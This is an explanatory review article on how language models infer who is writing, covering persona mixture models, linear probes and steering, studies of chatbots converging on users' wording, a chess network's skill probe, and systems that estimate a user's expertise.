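# How Language Models Infer and Adopt a Speaker's Knowledge, Style and Persona

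## How predicting text leads a model to infer who is speaking

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. What it writes depends heavily on the text it starts from, including any signs of who wrote that text. A question in a physician's shorthand can get a technical reply, while the same question in a worried relative's words can get a plainer one. On request, a model will also write as a physicist or a ten-year-old. There are two broad explanations for this. The model may form an internal estimate of who is speaking, how much that person knows and how they write, and this estimate may then shape what comes next. Or the model may just carry over words and phrases from the text in front of it, without estimating anything about the speaker. The two are hard to tell apart from the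 model's output alone, and a model may well do both.

### Why it helps to guess the writer

*Context Collapse* (2026) gives the standard definition of a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far (the context), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the context and predicts again. Early models used only the last few words, but current ones use a whole document or conversation, so a cue in the first line can affect a prediction pages later.

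Developers train a model on enormous amounts of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that came next in the text. Before anyone makes it into an assistant, the model is called a base model.

The unfinished sentence "The chest pain came back last night, so I" could come from a patient or a doctor. A patient might continue with "took an aspirin and tried to sleep", while a doctor writing up the case might continue with "repeated the ECG". A predictor with no information about the writer has to divide its probability between the two endings, and does poorly on both. If an earlier abbreviation suggests that the writer is likely a doctor, the predictor can put most of the probability on the ECG. Training text rarely comes with a label giving the writer's profession, but training rewards the use of clues such as vocabulary, spelling and what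 the writer chooses to explain.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this down as a mixture over speakers:

$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_{z} p(u \mid c, z)\; p(z \mid c)$$

Here $u$ is the next utterance, $c$ is the context and $z$ is a possible speaker, including their mood, beliefs and goals. The term $p(z \mid c)$ is how probable that speaker is given the text so far, and $p(u \mid c, z)$ is how probable the utterance is if that speaker is writing. Multiplying the two terms and summing over all the speakers gives the overall probability of the utterance. (Kang and colleagues use an integral because speakers vary continuously; a sum is the equivalent for a list of separate speakers.) When the context reveals little about the speaker, many speakers remain possible and the continuations vary widely.

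An example with invented numbers shows the formula at work. Suppose one writer in ten on a health forum is a doctor. Doctors write "MI", for myocardial infarction, when they mean a heart attack with probability 0.3, and everyone else does so with probability 0.01. A post contains "MI". The probability that a doctor wrote it is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.03}{0.039} \approx 0.77$$

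Suppose also that the probability of the next word being "troponin", a protein hospitals measure to diagnose heart attacks, is 0.2 if the writer is a doctor and 0.002 if not. Before "MI" appeared, the overall probability of "troponin" was about 0.02. After "MI", it is 0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.002, or about 0.15, which is about seven times as high.

On this imaginary forum, "troponin" follows "MI" about 15% of the time, so a program that only counted pairs of words would also arrive at 0.15, even with nothing in it corresponding to a doctor. The formula describes the text but doesn't show what happens inside the model. The same is true of the more general version in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), which treats each document as if a hidden context were drawn first and the words were then drawn to fit it.

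### Andreas's argument

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models, when predicting the next word, sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context. It also argues that these representations causally affect the text that follows, much as a person's intentions affect what they say. Andreas does not claim that models are like people in general.

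The cleanest evidence comes from a toy experiment in which Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three equal groups of authors. The first group believes a set of propositions A, the second believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with a single author and ten propositions, and trained a small neural network to predict them without giving it any information about the authors. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but knowing which group an article's author belongs to makes the rest of the article easier to predict.

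A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author 98% of the time, which may be close to the best possible accuracy. If A and B are equal in size and share nothing, and each token is one proposition, one in sixteen articles by an author who believes everything will open with five propositions from the same set. No reader could yet recognise the author of those articles, and those cases alone would lower accuracy by about two percentage points.

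Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles and had it generate text. It produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. This result distinguishes more directly between the two explanations, because the network had no earlier text in the article to copy wording from.

For larger models, Andreas relied on other people's experiments. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit predicted whether reviewers' ratings were good or bad with 92% accuracy, although the network had not been trained on ratings. Forcing the unit to one extreme or the other made the network write praise or complaints. Andreas also used results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt,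 about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% with one full of conspiracy theories. None of these prompts contained facts relevant to the test questions, so the model could not have copied the answers from them. But the professor prompt included an explicit statement that the professor wanted to tell the truth, so its effect is weaker evidence that a model can infer an author's aims from the writing alone.

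Andreas also showed a version of GPT-3 predicting different expectations for different people. Given a story in which Pat, a physicist, watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum, the model continued with Pat predicting that they fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model continued with Pat predicting that the ball would land first, and added that this was wrong.

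The same model could also lose track of an author within three sentences. In one sample, the narrator said they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then remembered her always making it. Such crude contradictions are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but Andreas's other reservations remain more relevant. The experiments tested only narrow aspects of belief and intention, all in English. Any beliefs a base model represents also belong to the author of a particular context, so the model as a whole has no single set of beliefs to find.

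### Reading a model's internal state, and changing it

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each of several dozen layers. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that researchers can record these activations. They can also replace them and see what changes.

Andreas's author classifier was a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the writer's profession, from a model's activations. A high score means that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. Laubrock gave six base models and their assistant versions German texts written by people and by AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not separate them well and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

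The probe may also have detected nothing beyond the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probes with classifiers given only the letters and words of the input. For statements comparing two numbers, wording alone predicts whether the statement is true with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a truth probe's high score there proves little. But when probes trained on those statements were tested on translations from Spanish to English, they were still right 97% of the time, while the wording-only classifier fell to chance. Something other than surface wording must have carried over. No such result exists yet for well-known probes of a chatbot user's age or education. Wording alone does about as well as these probes, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the model has a user model, meaning an internal representation of the person it is talking to.

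Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over texts that show some trait, then subtract the average over texts that lack it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) connects steering to the mixture formula. On their account, words in the context add evidence about a hidden concept such as a persona (a character, real or invented, whose knowledge, traits and manner the text expresses), while steering changes how probable the concept was before that evidence.

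In the forum example, the odds that the writer is a doctor start at 1 to 9, and "MI" multiplies them by thirty, because doctors are thirty times as likely as non-doctors to write it. Steering toward "doctor" would be like moving to a forum with more doctors. If it raised the starting odds to 1 to 3, "MI" would bring them to 10 to 1, a probability of about 0.91 instead of 0.77. Bigelow and colleagues varied both the number of examples of a persona in the prompt and the strength of the steering. On data they had not used for fitting, their equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities that the model (Llama-3.1-8B) gave, averaged over five personas. The equation fits the model's behaviour very closely, but this does not show that the network carries out the calculation step by step.

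A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), simple classifiers could identify most parts of speech from such features. The study also gave every word a random label and retrained the classifiers to estimate how much of their success came from memorising particular words. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent "doctor" might only respond to a particular term, such as "MI".

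### From many voices to one

Post-training turns a base model into a chat assistant. The model first learns to imitate example dialogues, and further training then favours the kinds of answer that people, or other AI systems, prefer. The resulting model has a default persona, usually called the Assistant. Kang and colleagues write that the likely speaker in a base model depends on the context, whereas post-training aims at one consistent voice, so the personality part of $z$ in their formula hardly changes with $c$. Their experiments compare how well base and post-trained models continue a real person's side of a conversation. The persona selection model, an account of where the Assistant's character comes from, starts from a similar view.

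The Assistant is supposed to keep a consistent voice, yet a helpful reply to a cardiologist should differ from a helpful reply to a frightened patient. People adapt to their listeners all the time while still sounding like themselves, and linguists have terms for this.

### How people adjust, and what copying could explain

A register is a variety of language suited to a situation or speaker, such as formal, technical or casual. Accommodation is how people adjust to one another as they communicate. The social psychologist Howard Giles has developed a theory of accommodation over some fifty years, and *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) summarises its present form. People who want to reduce social distance tend to make their speech more like the other person's, while people who want to mark a difference make it less similar. They also adjust to what the other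 person knows, and can overdo it, for example by speaking more slowly and simply than the listener would like.

A speaker converges with another by using a feature of language more often than usual right after the other speaker has used it. A model could do this by copying, but copying doesn't help much with adjusting to what the other person knows. For example, explaining troponin to someone who has only said "heart attack" takes words that person never used.

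Language models can copy text using induction heads, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes as a central copying mechanism. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "troponin" followed "MI" earlier in a conversation, an induction head makes "troponin" more likely the next time "MI" appears. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second type of induction head that copies whole words by meaning and is also used to translate them. When they disabled the heads that copy token by token, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. So a reply that restates a doctor's meaning in different words may still be a kind of copying.

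A model could match a speaker's style without inferring anything about the speaker, and any claim about inferred speakers has to address that possibility. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, lean towards an explanation of this kind. They had sixteen models continue existing dialogues and compared the results with what the human speakers had originally said. The models strongly matched the style of the preceding turn, in many cases more than the people had, and base models generally did so more than their post-trained versions. Some of the excess was an artefact, because a base model that seldom uses words like "some" or "many" will seem to match a previous turn that also lacks them. Blevins and colleagues doubt that the cause is anything like human accommodation, which serves social goals. They suspect that models learn to keep a style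 consistent because they train on complete documents, often by one author.

Andreas's argument begins from the same fact, that documents by a single author tend to be consistent. This consistency could mean that a good predictor should represent the author, or that it should repeat what it has just read. Blevins and colleagues also found that, on most measures, a model's first turn resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it was replacing more than those of the other speaker, and the human turns showed the same pattern. Copying indiscriminately from recent text would not produce this pattern, but the prompts labeled the speaker of each turn, so copying guided by those labels might.

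## ChatGPT copies the wording of its users

Blevins and colleagues had models continue existing dialogues, so nobody was talking to the model. A later study, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026), used real conversations with ChatGPT. They came from WildChat, a corpus of about one million conversations that users had agreed to share. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 when these conversations took place, and those models are now several generations old.

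Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations of two to ten exchanges in each of English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and compared them with two English corpora of people talking to each other. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations from websites for English learners, and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus contains chat-room messages between people asking for and giving help with the Ubuntu operating system.

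### The convergence score

The score compares two probabilities:

$$P(\text{reply has the feature} \mid \text{previous message has it}) - P(\text{reply has the feature})$$

ChatGPT's score for negation in English (words such as "not" or "never") is .213. If 40% of its replies overall contained a negation, that score would mean 61.3% of its replies to messages containing a negation had one too. A score of zero means the previous message makes no difference, and a negative score means the speaker tends to avoid what the other has just used.

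Blevins applied this to nine classes of function words and to the 100 most frequent nouns in each corpus. People mostly choose function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, without thinking. The English results are below, and the function-word column gives the average over the nine classes.

| Speaker | Function words | Negation alone | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | .068 | .213 | .442 |
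| ChatGPT's users | .035 | .081 | .141 |
| People in DailyDialog | .036 | −.005 | .132 |
| Ubuntu, person asking | .022 | .012 | .104 |
| Ubuntu, person helping | .020 | .011 | .103 |

ChatGPT converged on its users about twice as much as they converged on it for function words, and about three times as much for nouns. The users' scores were close to those of people talking to each other, except for negation, where users converged on ChatGPT but the human pairs showed no significant effect. Blevins suggests that ChatGPT's very high score for negation may have caused the users to converge.

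ChatGPT also scored higher than its users in all the other languages, on both averages. Its function-word average ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian. The high Italian figure is weaker evidence of copying because the Italian word list covered only five of the nine classes, and one of them (quantifiers, such as "some" and "many") contributes half the total. The scores showed no consistent trend from turn to turn either. Ten of the 32 trend lines, one for each combination of language, speaker and kind of feature, had a significant slope, but some of these rose and others fell.

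### Copying or staying on topic

If a user asks for help with a marketing plan, the reply will contain the word "market", but it would be odd to call this an adjustment to the user's style. Topic alone could therefore explain part of the noun score, though it is unclear how much.

A shared topic can produce the English noun scores in the table without any copying. Suppose one conversation in twenty is about marketing, and the word "market" appears only in those conversations. There, ChatGPT uses it in 46% of its messages and the user in 15%, because users write much less. Within those conversations, neither side's wording depends on the other's last message. If a user's message contains "market", the conversation must be about marketing, so the chance that the reply contains the word is 46%. ChatGPT's overall rate is 2.3%, so its score is .46 − .023, or about .44. The same calculation gives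 the user a score of .15 − .0075, or about .14. Both scores are almost exactly those in the table.

The numbers are invented to fit, so the example shows only that topic and message length could produce such scores. It also assumes that the overall rate pools conversations on every subject, which seems to be how Blevins calculated it. But the difference in length does occur in real conversations. In the WildChat conversations with GPT-4o analysed in *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026), the median user message was 18 tokens long and the median reply was 271.

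For languages covered by WordNet, a lexical database, Blevins tried to limit the problem by keeping only nouns with at least one synonym listed there, so that each use would reflect a choice of word. The English list still includes "code", "file" and "student", and it is hard to answer a question about an error in someone's code without using the word "code".

The function-word scores are better evidence. Articles and prepositions occur in texts on any subject, and ChatGPT's longer replies should lower its scores. If 95% of its replies contain a preposition, its score for prepositions cannot exceed .05, however closely it copies the user. Yet ChatGPT scored higher than its users in all nine classes in English. Some of this may come from content, since a question about why a program doesn't run is likely to get a reply containing "doesn't". Longer requests may also get longer replies, which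 contain more words of every class.

So ChatGPT's wording clearly depends on its user's, but copying or staying on topic would be enough to produce these scores. (Neither is a complete account of how models respond to wording, since some phrasings of a question get plainer replies that copying does not explain.)

### The same turn, written by a person and by a model

Unlike WildChat, the turn-replacement study has a human reply to compare with each model reply. Blevins and colleagues used DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews to test Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model received at least five turns of a conversation before writing its own. In 79% of model-corpus combinations, the models' replies reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the human replies did. They also matched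 its length more closely in 62% of combinations. The models reused more proper nouns, such as names of people and places, than people did in only 35% of combinations.

Base models tended to converge more than post-trained ones, but post-trained models repeated proper nouns more than base models or people did. Post-trained models used some function words, such as "and", so often that their replies matched the previous turn less closely. Larger models were slightly closer to the human level on three of the four measures, but the differences were not significant, so the study gives little reason to expect the behaviour to disappear as models grow.

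*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) reanalyses the DailyDialog part of these data. It counts how often a reply reuses grammatical rules from the turn before it, such as the rule that a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun. Post-trained models reused more rules than base models in all eight pairs, which at first seems to contradict the finding about base models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 16% to 22%. Every post-trained model also reused more rules than the people whose turns it replaced.

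But post-trained models write replies with more grammatical structure, so their replies share more rules with any text. They also overlapped more with unrelated turns from other conversations. When Eberstadt compared replies containing the same number of different rules, a post-trained model's odds of reusing a given rule were about 40% lower than its base model's. In this comparison, base models' odds were roughly two to two and a half times those of people, while three of the eight post-trained models did not differ detectably from people. This fits the original finding. Post-training seems to weaken the tendency to repeat, but it also produces fuller replies, which make the repetition look stronger.

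All sixteen models' replies were also closer to the previous turn in vocabulary and meaning than people's replies were. Eberstadt declines to call this convergence, because a reply that only repeats the topic would also score well.

### Two GPT-4o agents and one topic

Another way to control for topic is to keep it the same in every conversation. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) did this in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*. They created seventeen GPT-4o agents, each instructed to write in a different style, and had every pair discuss what makes a good day. They discarded twelve conversations that got stuck in repeating patterns, which left 124.

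Kandra and colleagues split each conversation in half and took the grammatical rules that one agent used in the second half. They then checked whether the other agent had used each rule in the first half, and whether an agent in an unrelated conversation had. For a rule of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22% higher within a conversation than across conversations. The same analysis of 650 telephone conversations between people in the Switchboard corpus gave about 26%. They had removed structures with identical wording, so repeated phrases can't explain the result.

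They also generated 520 conversations between one pair of agents and found that the two grew steadily more alike in grammar as they talked. This result is weaker than the first because both agents were GPT-4o given a style, and if each drifted back towards GPT-4o's usual way of writing, they would grow more alike without adapting to each other. The second test doesn't guard against this. The first does, because it also compares agents from different conversations, which would grow more alike too if they were all drifting back in the same way.

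Kandra and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o conditions its writing on the conversation so far, somewhat as people tend to reuse a construction they have just heard, except that it can keep far more of the exact wording available. They do not think the model keeps an explicit representation of its partner's language.

### Whether users drift towards the chatbot

Blevins found no consistent change over turns, while Chen and colleagues report that users become more similar to the chatbot as a conversation goes on. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five exchanges. They compared the rates of ten kinds of function word in each message with the rates in the partner's previous message, and then with those in a random message from a different conversation. The difference between the two similarities measures how closely a speaker matches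 this particular partner.

On this measure too, the model matched its users more than they matched it, with an average difference of .068 against .037. (Blevins's function-word scores are almost the same, but in different units.) The model's matching was strongest in its first reply, where the difference was .171, and then settled at .068 with no further trend. The users' difference grew by about .004 per turn, entirely through two classes of word, the forms of "I" and the forms of "you".

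Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Blevins recorded only whether a message contained any personal pronoun. If a user goes from five uses of "I" in a message to one, Chen and colleagues' rates change a lot, but Blevins's score stays the same. Blevins also points out that steady coordination can add up. For example, a user might start with ten pronouns per hundred words while the chatbot uses four. If the user drops half a pronoun per hundred words after each reply, coordination per turn is constant, but the two styles keep getting closer.

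The drift is small. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of conversations, and the trend was no longer significant when Chen and colleagues left out the first of the ten turns. They explain the drift as users moving towards GPT-4o's usual style, which rarely uses "I". But users moving towards a style that GPT-4o has everywhere should also have become more similar to its messages in other conversations, and in Chen and colleagues' own comparison they did not overall. The increase was concentrated in a mixed group of conversations that included role-play, translation and brainstorming, and there was none in coding. Perhaps users and GPT-4o were settling into a shared format, such as a scene in which both speak as characters.

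Other evidence on users is mixed. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews older experiments in which people reused a partner's language more when they believed the partner was a computer, apparently because they thought of computers as limited. In a 2025 experiment with speech, people matched a partner's sentence structure less when they believed the same partner was artificial. *Mind the Style* (2026) varied a chatbot's style during a short navigation task and found only limited changes in how people wrote to it. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference abstract on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that users and the AI converged in meaning about 77% of the time but diverged in language about 57% of the time, and that the AI adapted to users more than they adapted to it.

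The model's early adjustment may help explain why one study found no convergence on its main measure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, measured how complicated each side's sentences were in 7,850 English conversations between people and various chatbots. On the main measure, the difference between the two sides shrank from the first eighth of the conversation to the last in 41% of conversations, compared with 47% when they shuffled the turns. But a model that adjusts in its first reply leaves little difference to close later. A second analysis, which let a change in one aspect of complexity match a change in another, did find convergence with the chatbots. It found convergence in only one of five human corpora, so the meaning of this result is unclear.

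### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the WildChat analysis on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from conversations between models and from games in which two players have to agree on what to call things.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) studied long conversations between recent models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. The models reused more and more wording as the conversations went on, but their messages did not become more similar in meaning. Some habits spread from one model to another. For example, partners of Claude Haiku began to use more bold type, which staying on topic wouldn't explain.

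When two people repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other, a long first description usually shrinks to a short label that only those two share. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports on 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents that played such a game. The agents' descriptions overlapped heavily in wording from the start and stayed long. The researchers then combined rounds from different pairs, so that the two "partners" had described the same shape but had never interacted. Among GPT-5 agents, the wording of these recombined pairs overlapped statistically as much as that of real pairs, whereas among people it overlapped less. So the agents' shared vocabulary in this game came from the task and from being copies of the same model. Because they were copies, the game is weak evidence of what GPT-5 does with a user who writes differently.

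*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired GPT-5.2 with people. In each of four rounds, one partner described twelve baskets, which have no obvious names, and the other had to put them in the right order. When both partners were people, their descriptions got shorter, the share of words they reused stayed about the same, and their accuracy rose by around four percentage points a round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, its descriptions shortened about as much, but the share of reused words fell and accuracy dropped by about fifteen percentage points a round. The prompt told the model to be concise, and the model ran without extended reasoning, so better settings might help. Still, a model that simply repeated the conversation's wording should have easily kept using a label that worked.

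How closely a model follows its user's style also depends on its training. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), models trained further on conversations rewritten in the styles of many personas followed a user's formality and use of emoji far more closely than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a standard post-trained model. Following a style can also make models less likely to follow other instructions. In a separate test of 200 requests with a checkable rule, such as a limit of three sentences, models obeyed the rule 86% of the time with no style to follow and 58% when the prompt also asked for a style.

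## Estimating skill from chess moves and typed questions

A chatbot can reuse its user's words without estimating who the user is. Chess records allow a cleaner test of whether a model estimates skill, because a player's strength affects every move but isn't recorded in the list of moves.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks' only task was to predict the next character. Karvonen gave them no rules, no picture of the board and no information about the players. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and usually beat the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games,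 every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not reciting games it had seen.

Chess organisations and websites measure strength with Elo ratings or something very similar, which they calculate from results. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score (counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half) is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

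A 100-point rating advantage gives an expected score of about 0.64, and a 500-point advantage gives about 0.95. Players who do better than expected gain points. Ratings normally run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals, according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), and 2500 puts a player at the 99.6th percentile on Lichess.

Knowing a player's strength helps to predict their moves. Suppose strong players spot a certain kind of winning capture 80% of the time and weak players spot it 30% of the time. One miss multiplies the odds that the player is weak by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and three misses multiply them by about 43. A network that keeps track of this will expect a fourth miss. (Maia-2, the chess model studied in *Playing Dumb* (2026), receives the player's rating as an input, so it doesn't have to work it out.)

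Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate White's rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35, since a few opening moves reveal little about a player's strength. The probe was off by 150 points on average, but a probe on an untrained, randomly initialized network was off by only 215. Most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so guessing 1725 every time would have been within 175 points for all of those games. When the players in a dataset are so similar, even a poor method makes small errors, which leaves a good method little room to do better.

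Karvonen therefore had the probe distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. By the formula, someone rated 2050 should score about 95% against someone rated 1550. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on the untrained one. An untrained network still passes on a scrambled version of its input, so 69.3% is roughly the accuracy a linear probe can get from the characters when the network has learned nothing about chess. The 90.5% accuracy would not hold for players of all ratings, because the task leaves out everyone between 1550 and 2050.

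### Changing the skill direction

Karvonen tested whether the network used this information by steering it with a direction computed from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The network played Stockfish with this direction added, subtracted or left out. The table shows the larger network's score over 5,000 games in each condition, with draws counting half.

| Start of the game | Direction subtracted | No change | Direction added |
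|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The drop when Karvonen subtracted the direction is fairly weak evidence, because interfering with activations can damage a network, although this one still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. The rise when the direction was added after random moves is much harder to explain as damage, because the network had been playing far below its ability and the change restored much of its performance.

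Karvonen's explanation is that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill. The probe was trained only on real games and might be unreliable on such strange positions, but the steering result also supports his explanation. Adding the skill direction made little difference in normal games, perhaps because the average rating in the training data, 1690, was already above the network's level.

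Copying earlier moves wouldn't produce this, since the network was choosing moves in positions it had not seen before. Only the quality of the earlier play carried over. The network may have been estimating the player's skill or just how good the moves had been so far, and Karvonen's experiments can't distinguish the two.

### People have no rating to check against

A chess rating is calculated from the results of many games. People who ask a chatbot about cameras or accounting have no comparable rating, so researchers often test estimates of their skill against how they rate themselves.

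Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, checked how good that standard is. They collected 515 conversations in which people used a shopping assistant to find the product that best fitted a story, such as a camera for photographing birds in flight. Participants first rated their own knowledge of the product and took a test in which they judged 30 factual statements about it. The ratings and the test scores agreed only weakly. People in the top fifth on the test found the right product slightly more often than people in the bottom fifth (40.4% against 35.9%), while self-described experts found it less often than self-described novices (36.4% against 44.4%). Kostric and colleagues conclude that the test is the better standard, though a gap of less than five points is weak support for that conclusion.

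They also had language models read the conversations and sort the participants into three levels. The models were right 21% to 52% of the time, depending on the model and the method. The middle level covered everyone between the bottom and top fifths, so always answering "intermediate" should be right about 60% of the time. The models were small or fairly old, but the conversations also differed little between levels. The top fifth mentioned 9.0 technical features per conversation and the bottom fifth 6.8, but the top fifth also wrote more in general. Technical features made up 62.6% of all the needs expressed by the top fifth and 59.8% of those expressed by the bottom fifth.

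More text from each person may not solve the problem. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models several years of messages from a company's Slack, a workplace chat program, and compared the models' estimates of 27 people's expertise with those people's self-ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average error ranged from 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 for GPT-4o. If the self-ratings were spread evenly over the scale, answering 50 every time would give an average error of about 25, and only the two Gemini models did better. Errors were relatively large for people who had written very few messages, but beyond that, errors did not fall steadily as the number of messages grew. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much workplace chat is small talk or scheduling, which reveals little about expertise.

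In all of this work on users, the researchers told the model to make an estimate. Other researchers have used probes for a user's level of education to study whether a chatbot forms such estimates without being asked.

### Adding the rhythm of typing

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a system that estimates a user's expertise afresh for each question they type. The system records how long the user holds down each key, the gaps between keys, the typing speed and the number of backspaces, and summarises these for each word. GPT-4.1 then receives the question, the typing summary and ten other questions from the same user, each labelled with the expertise level the user reported for it. Its instructions are to start from the user's usual level and normally move by no more than one level, for example down if the user hesitated over the technical terms.

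Park and colleagues tested this on 40 students of chemistry, computer science or business. Each student spent 25 minutes with a chatbot on a task in each of the three subjects, so two of the three tasks were usually outside their own field. Before sending a question, they rated their expertise on it as novice, beginner, intermediate, proficient or expert. The students could not copy and paste, and they asked 1,270 questions in total.

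| Method | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| In-Dialogue Learning, the best earlier method tested | 1.162 |
| Always answering "novice" (calculated from the ratings) | 0.947 |
| GPT-4.1 with typing only | 0.790 |
| GPT-4.1 with the question only | 0.488 |
| ExPerT, with both | 0.398 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that ExPerT's error is 65.7% lower than the best earlier method's. But the students called themselves novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions, so always answering "novice" would have beaten all four earlier methods. As with the chess ratings, it is hard to judge how good an error is when most people in the dataset are alike. ExPerT still does much better than a constant answer.

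Its ten labelled examples may account for much of this. Someone who has called themselves a novice on several chemistry questions will probably do so on the next one, and none of the comparisons tested a rule that just repeats a person's usual rating for the subject. The system did worse when the examples came from other people. The contribution of the typing data is also uncertain. The version without typing data had simpler instructions that didn't tell the model to start from the user's usual level, so some of the improvement from 0.488 to 0.398 could come from the instructions.

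The typing data did seem to help in one case. A student who reported being an expert asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two methods of scheduling tasks in an operating system. GPT-4.1 classified this as a novice's request for an overview when it had only the words. It answered "expert" when it also had the typing data, which showed that the student had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections. But its stated reasons also included a similar question among the student's labelled examples.

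The students preferred tailored replies. In the main study they saw two replies to each question, without knowing that one had been written for the level they had reported. They rated the tailored replies 4.36 out of 5 on average and the others 3.71. Sixteen students later returned to rate new replies to their old questions. Replies written without information about their level averaged 3.59, those fitted to their own rating of their level 4.01, and those fitted to ExPerT's estimate 3.98. The last two did not differ significantly.

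Nobody in either study rated a reply deliberately written for the wrong level. The prompt for tailored replies also contained advice on how to explain things to readers at each level, while the ordinary replies were written without it. So it is unclear how much of the preference for tailored replies came from getting the level right and how much from the fuller instructions.

### Asking before answering

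Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, argue that a question often reveals too little about the person asking it, since anyone can paste in a sentence full of jargon. Their system, PASSING, therefore questions the user before giving a final answer. It first drafts an answer and lists the concepts a reader would need to understand it. It then chooses from 13 strategies for what to ask about, such as testing the difference between two similar concepts, and eight for how to ask, such as starting with a simple part of a difficult idea. After each reply, it fills in a form with five headings, including what the user knows and how they reason. When the form is full or the system reaches its limit on questions, it assigns the user one of five levels, from novice to expert, and writes the final answer for that level.

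In Cao and Huang's example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures reveal fainter objects. PASSING asks whether they know how light-gathering power differs from magnification, and the user says they had always thought a bigger aperture was mainly for zooming in. PASSING then asks how they would collect more rainwater. The user suggests a wider opening and guesses that a bigger telescope might catch more light too. PASSING places them at the second of the five levels and explains that doubling the aperture's diameter roughly quadruples the light it collects.

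Cao and Huang developed the questioning strategies by having PASSING talk to simulated users, which were language models with an assigned level, a personality and a list of concepts they were supposed to know. Some could refuse to answer. The main test also used simulated users, with new personalities. PASSING asked 1.2 questions on average and identified the right level 77% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. Of its 64 mistakes across the four combinations of model and question set, 54 were off by one level.

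The competing methods were right 16% to 22% of the time, where chance is 20%. This comparison shows very little about guessing a user's level silently. The opening questions came from exam-style benchmarks, and Cao and Huang assigned the users' levels separately, so the wording could not have revealed a user's level. Real novices and experts would often word their questions differently.

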